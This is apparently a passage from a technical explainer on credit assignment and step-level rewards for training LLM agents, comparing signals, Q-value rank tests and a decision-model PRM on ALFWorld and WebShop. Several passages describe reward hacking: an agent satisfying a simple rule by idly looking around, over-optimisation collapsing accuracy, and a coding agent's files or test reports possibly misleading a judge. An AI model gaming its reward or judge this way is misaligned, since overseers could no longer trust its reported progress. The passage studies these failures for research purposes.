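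The choice of training code also affects success rates. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained the same model on WebShop with plain GRPO in two research groups' code. It succeeded on 59.1% of tasks in the first and 65.8% in the second, which marks the buttons on each page. They also found that in the first group's code, which many published WebShop results rely on, 91% of the validation goals in an environment are also training goals for a given group of attempts.

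### Comparing scores with Q-values

A signal can also be tested without training an agent. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a signal's scores rank actions in the same order as a strong reference policy's Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected reward if the reference policy takes over after that action.

Suppose the search agent has established that Utzon was born in Denmark, and a program scores four possible next searches:

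| Next search | Reference policy's Q-value | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey heights of Danish hills | 0.96 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Highest hill in Denmark | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Utzon's birthplace, again | 0.92 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Highest mountain in Spain | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the actions two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

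Four actions make six pairs. Signal A misorders only the first two searches, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Signal B misorders only the last two, so it has the same τ. Because τ depends only on order, a program can compare signals on different scales, such as a probability and a change in log belief.

Although signals A and B have equal correlations, an agent that always took the highest-scored action would choose well with B but not with A. Rank correlation also ignores the size of an error, which matters in training because the size of a score affects the size of the update.

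### Prompting a model beat newer methods

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models and more than 1,200 experiments. Simple prompting baselines consistently ranked actions better than recent methods for scoring steps, such as those that use a model's confidence, self-distillation or the similarity between text embeddings. This result held across model sizes, environments and forms of observation. Methods from the same family performed similarly, so choosing a family seems to matter more than refining a method within it. *SignalBench*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports the same main findings.

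Two of the six authors, Auzina and Strüber, had developed a dense signal of their own in the ΔBelief-RL paper, where they are the first two authors.

One possible reason for the result is that a prompted model can recognise a useful action before that action produces any evidence. A search that returns a promising list of links may barely change the probability of the right answer, which is why TRACE spreads credit over neighbouring turns. The prompted model can tell from the list that the agent is about to find the evidence.

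A prompted model can beat the other methods and still be inaccurate, as the judges' mistakes on AgentProcessBench show. Prompting also doesn't always beat a trained PRM. Web-Shepherd, a trained PRM, chose web actions better than a prompted GPT-4o-mini, although o1-mini found mistakes in mathematics better than the Qwen team's PRM.

### A well-aligned reward that ruined a policy

The ranking test uses a fixed set of states and actions, while training changes both. Singh and colleagues show how a reward can pass an offline test and still do harm. They test whether the update from a step reward points in the same direction as an independent estimate of the update that would most improve accuracy. They remove the part that reweighting whole solutions could produce, so the test measures only what the step scores add.

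The step rewards from sampled continuations had a cosine of 0.84 with this estimate, where 1 means the same direction. Shuffling those rewards within each solution reduced the cosine to −0.01, so the test could distinguish an informative signal from an uninformative one. A log-ratio reward in the style of PRIME also had a cosine of −0.01.

But when Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, although the cosine stayed at 0.97 or above. The policy's outputs became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting policy was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. They think the policy over-optimised a reward that still pointed in the right direction.

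A related test, which also accounts for noise and the compute used to generate tokens, ranked rewards computed from sampled continuations in the same order as training did. However, it overestimated the accuracy reached after training with each reward by one to two points, about as much as the gains it was supposed to detect. Offline tests therefore seem more useful for rejecting bad signals than for approving good ones.

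In *FLARE* (2026), a reward model that ranked coding agents' finished attempts well also improved reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks, in a comparison that changed only the reward. Because the trainer combined the step scores into one advantage for the whole attempt, the experiment supports the model's ranking of attempts but doesn't test whether it ranks individual actions well.

### When the reference policy is too strong

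The Q-values in the table are close together because a strong policy can recover from almost any search. If it reads the old travel page about Himmelbjerget, it checks the claim and moves on. The weaker agent from earlier sections would succeed 80% of the time after asking for survey heights, but 25% of the time after searching for the highest hill, which leads it to the travel page. Suppose it would succeed 45% of the time after repeating the birthplace search and 10% after turning to Spain. This agent would then do better to repeat the birthplace search than to search for the highest hill. A signal that matched the reference policy's Q-values perfectly would have a τ of 0.67 with this agent's own Q-values.

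*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in mathematics. It rewards each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes a policy's chance of reaching a correct answer. This policy is called the *prover*. A very strong prover can finish the solution whether or not the last step was useful, so nearly every step has an advantage close to zero. A very weak prover fails either way, so the advantages are again close to zero.

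Using the learner itself as the prover doesn't help either. Policy-gradient training already weights actions by the learner's advantages on average, so adding those exact advantages again doesn't change the direction of the expected update. In practice, better estimates of the advantages can still reduce noise, as in VinePPO. To add new information, the prover must differ from the learner but still succeed more often after the learner's better steps. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover could even be weaker than the learner.

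PRMs trained to predict such advantages were used with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, they raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome reward models and needed five to six times fewer samples. These gains were measured on mathematics problems, where the program can restart a solution from any line.

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) tested whether values learned from one agent's attempts can guide another. A value model trained on attempts by the small model Phi-3-mini doubled that agent's success on WebShop by helping it choose actions. It helped other agents less, because they reached states and proposed actions unlike those in its training data. The mismatch in the Utzon example is therefore a reason to expect a strong reference policy to help less, but still to help somewhat.

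A developer could measure the mismatch by estimating Q-values under both the learner and a stronger policy. Using fifty states, four actions per state and eight continuations per action would require 1,600 continuations for each policy. Each estimate would have a standard error of up to 0.18, so the test would detect only large disagreements.

### One yes-or-no question per step

Fan and colleagues then trained agents on zero-shot judgements, which come from a judge with no training on the task. Their judge is Jev 1.13, a closed model from TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. They call such a model a decision model, and their method DM-PRM.

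After each attempt, the program sends the decision model the task and a log of every action and observation, including whether the attempt succeeded. For each step, it asks whether that step made progress. The answer is a probability p, which the program turns into a credit:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group of attempts. The program then adds wc, where w is a weight, to the advantage from GRPO or another method. If μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.2, a visit to a new room with a score of 0.48 gets a credit of +1.65, and a pointless command with a score of 0.06 gets −0.45. The floor of 0.1 prevents trivial differences in score from producing large credits, which could otherwise happen in groups where every attempt fails.

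Before any agent training, the decision model's scores already separated many good steps from bad ones. In ALFWorld, picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.07 for picking up a different object.

The table shows the success rate of a Qwen2.5 agent with 1.5 billion parameters under three training methods. One of them, GraphGPO, links the states the agent visited across its attempts into a graph and credits each action by how close it brings the agent to success.

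| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are large and appeared in all three pairs of ALFWorld runs. Its WebShop gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller than the spread between runs. Training and validation goals overlapped, so Fan and colleagues also trained agents on a split that keeps them separate. On that split, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on one run of each method.

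Scoring cost about $0.12 per batch of 128 attempts, and fees for a full ALFWorld run came to about $19. The run still finished sooner than plain GRPO because the agent learned to complete tasks in fewer turns.

A simple rule worked much worse than the decision model. The rule gave 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step, and 0 to the rest. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 training iterations, with one run per method, success in new rooms was 5.2% with the rule, 26.4% with plain GRPO and 82.9% with DM-PRM. The comparison shows that not every kind of step credit would have worked, although a run with shuffled scores would have been a closer control.

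### Accurate scores that taught an agent not to buy

On WebShop, the same formula initially discouraged the agent from buying products, which it must do to complete the task. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases had an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. These scores may well have been accurate, but subtracting the same mean from all of them gave most purchases negative credit and most searches positive credit. Over three iterations of a pilot run, the number of attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128.

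Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They also reduced the weight from 1 to 0.3, because at the higher weight the agent learned to buy late.

The problem came from comparing steps from different states. Within a single state, Q-values and advantages rank actions in the same order because they differ only by the value of that state. Across states, the rankings can differ. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, an action that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state can have a higher Q-value than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor state. A signal could therefore score perfectly on a test that compares actions within each state and still produce misleading credit when a trainer pools its scores across states.

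### Has credit assignment been solved?

The DM-PRM paper's experiments don't justify its title. They test one small agent on two familiar benchmarks, with at most 50 steps per attempt in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Software agents often take more steps, and their actions don't fall into a few clear types such as "search" and "buy".

The method also uses more human guidance than "zero-shot" suggests. The ALFWorld question includes a description of what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent has not searched. Fan and colleagues trained no PRM on step labels, but for WebShop they chose among four wordings of the question by testing them on scripted attempts whose good and bad steps they already knew.

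DM-PRM is an outcome-anchored signal because its decision model is given the outcome of the attempt, and hindsight makes a step easier to judge. The scores did not simply repeat the outcome, which explained 7% of their variation in the first 25 iterations of one ALFWorld run, while the kind of step explained 39%. The paper does not test how well the method works without a reliable outcome.

### Choosing between a trained PRM and a prompted model

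A prompted model needs no large set of step labels, like a belief-change reward, but it can also assess an action on tasks with many right answers, as a trained PRM can. DM-PRM is also inexpensive, which weakens the argument for using the agent's own probabilities just to save money.

Belief-change rewards still make sense when the developer has a short reference answer and can't send transcripts to an outside service. Collecting labels to train a PRM is worthwhile only if the PRM ranks actions better than a prompted model on the developer's own tasks. This is most likely on specialised tasks that general models judge badly, or when a small model has to score actions quickly. Fan and colleagues compared their decision model with Claude Sonnet 5 on price and speed, but did not train agents with scores from a large language model or a trained PRM, so their results don't show which of the three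 would train the best agent.

The policy can still learn to exploit a prompted model's scores. The ALFWorld run showed no sign of this in the first 25 iterations, when failed attempts almost never had a higher average score than the median successful one. But ALFWorld gives the agent little room to exploit the scores, because the agent picks its actions from a list and the decision model sees only those actions and the environment's replies, not the agent's reasoning. A coding agent writes files, comments and test reports, any of which could lead a judge to overrate its progress.
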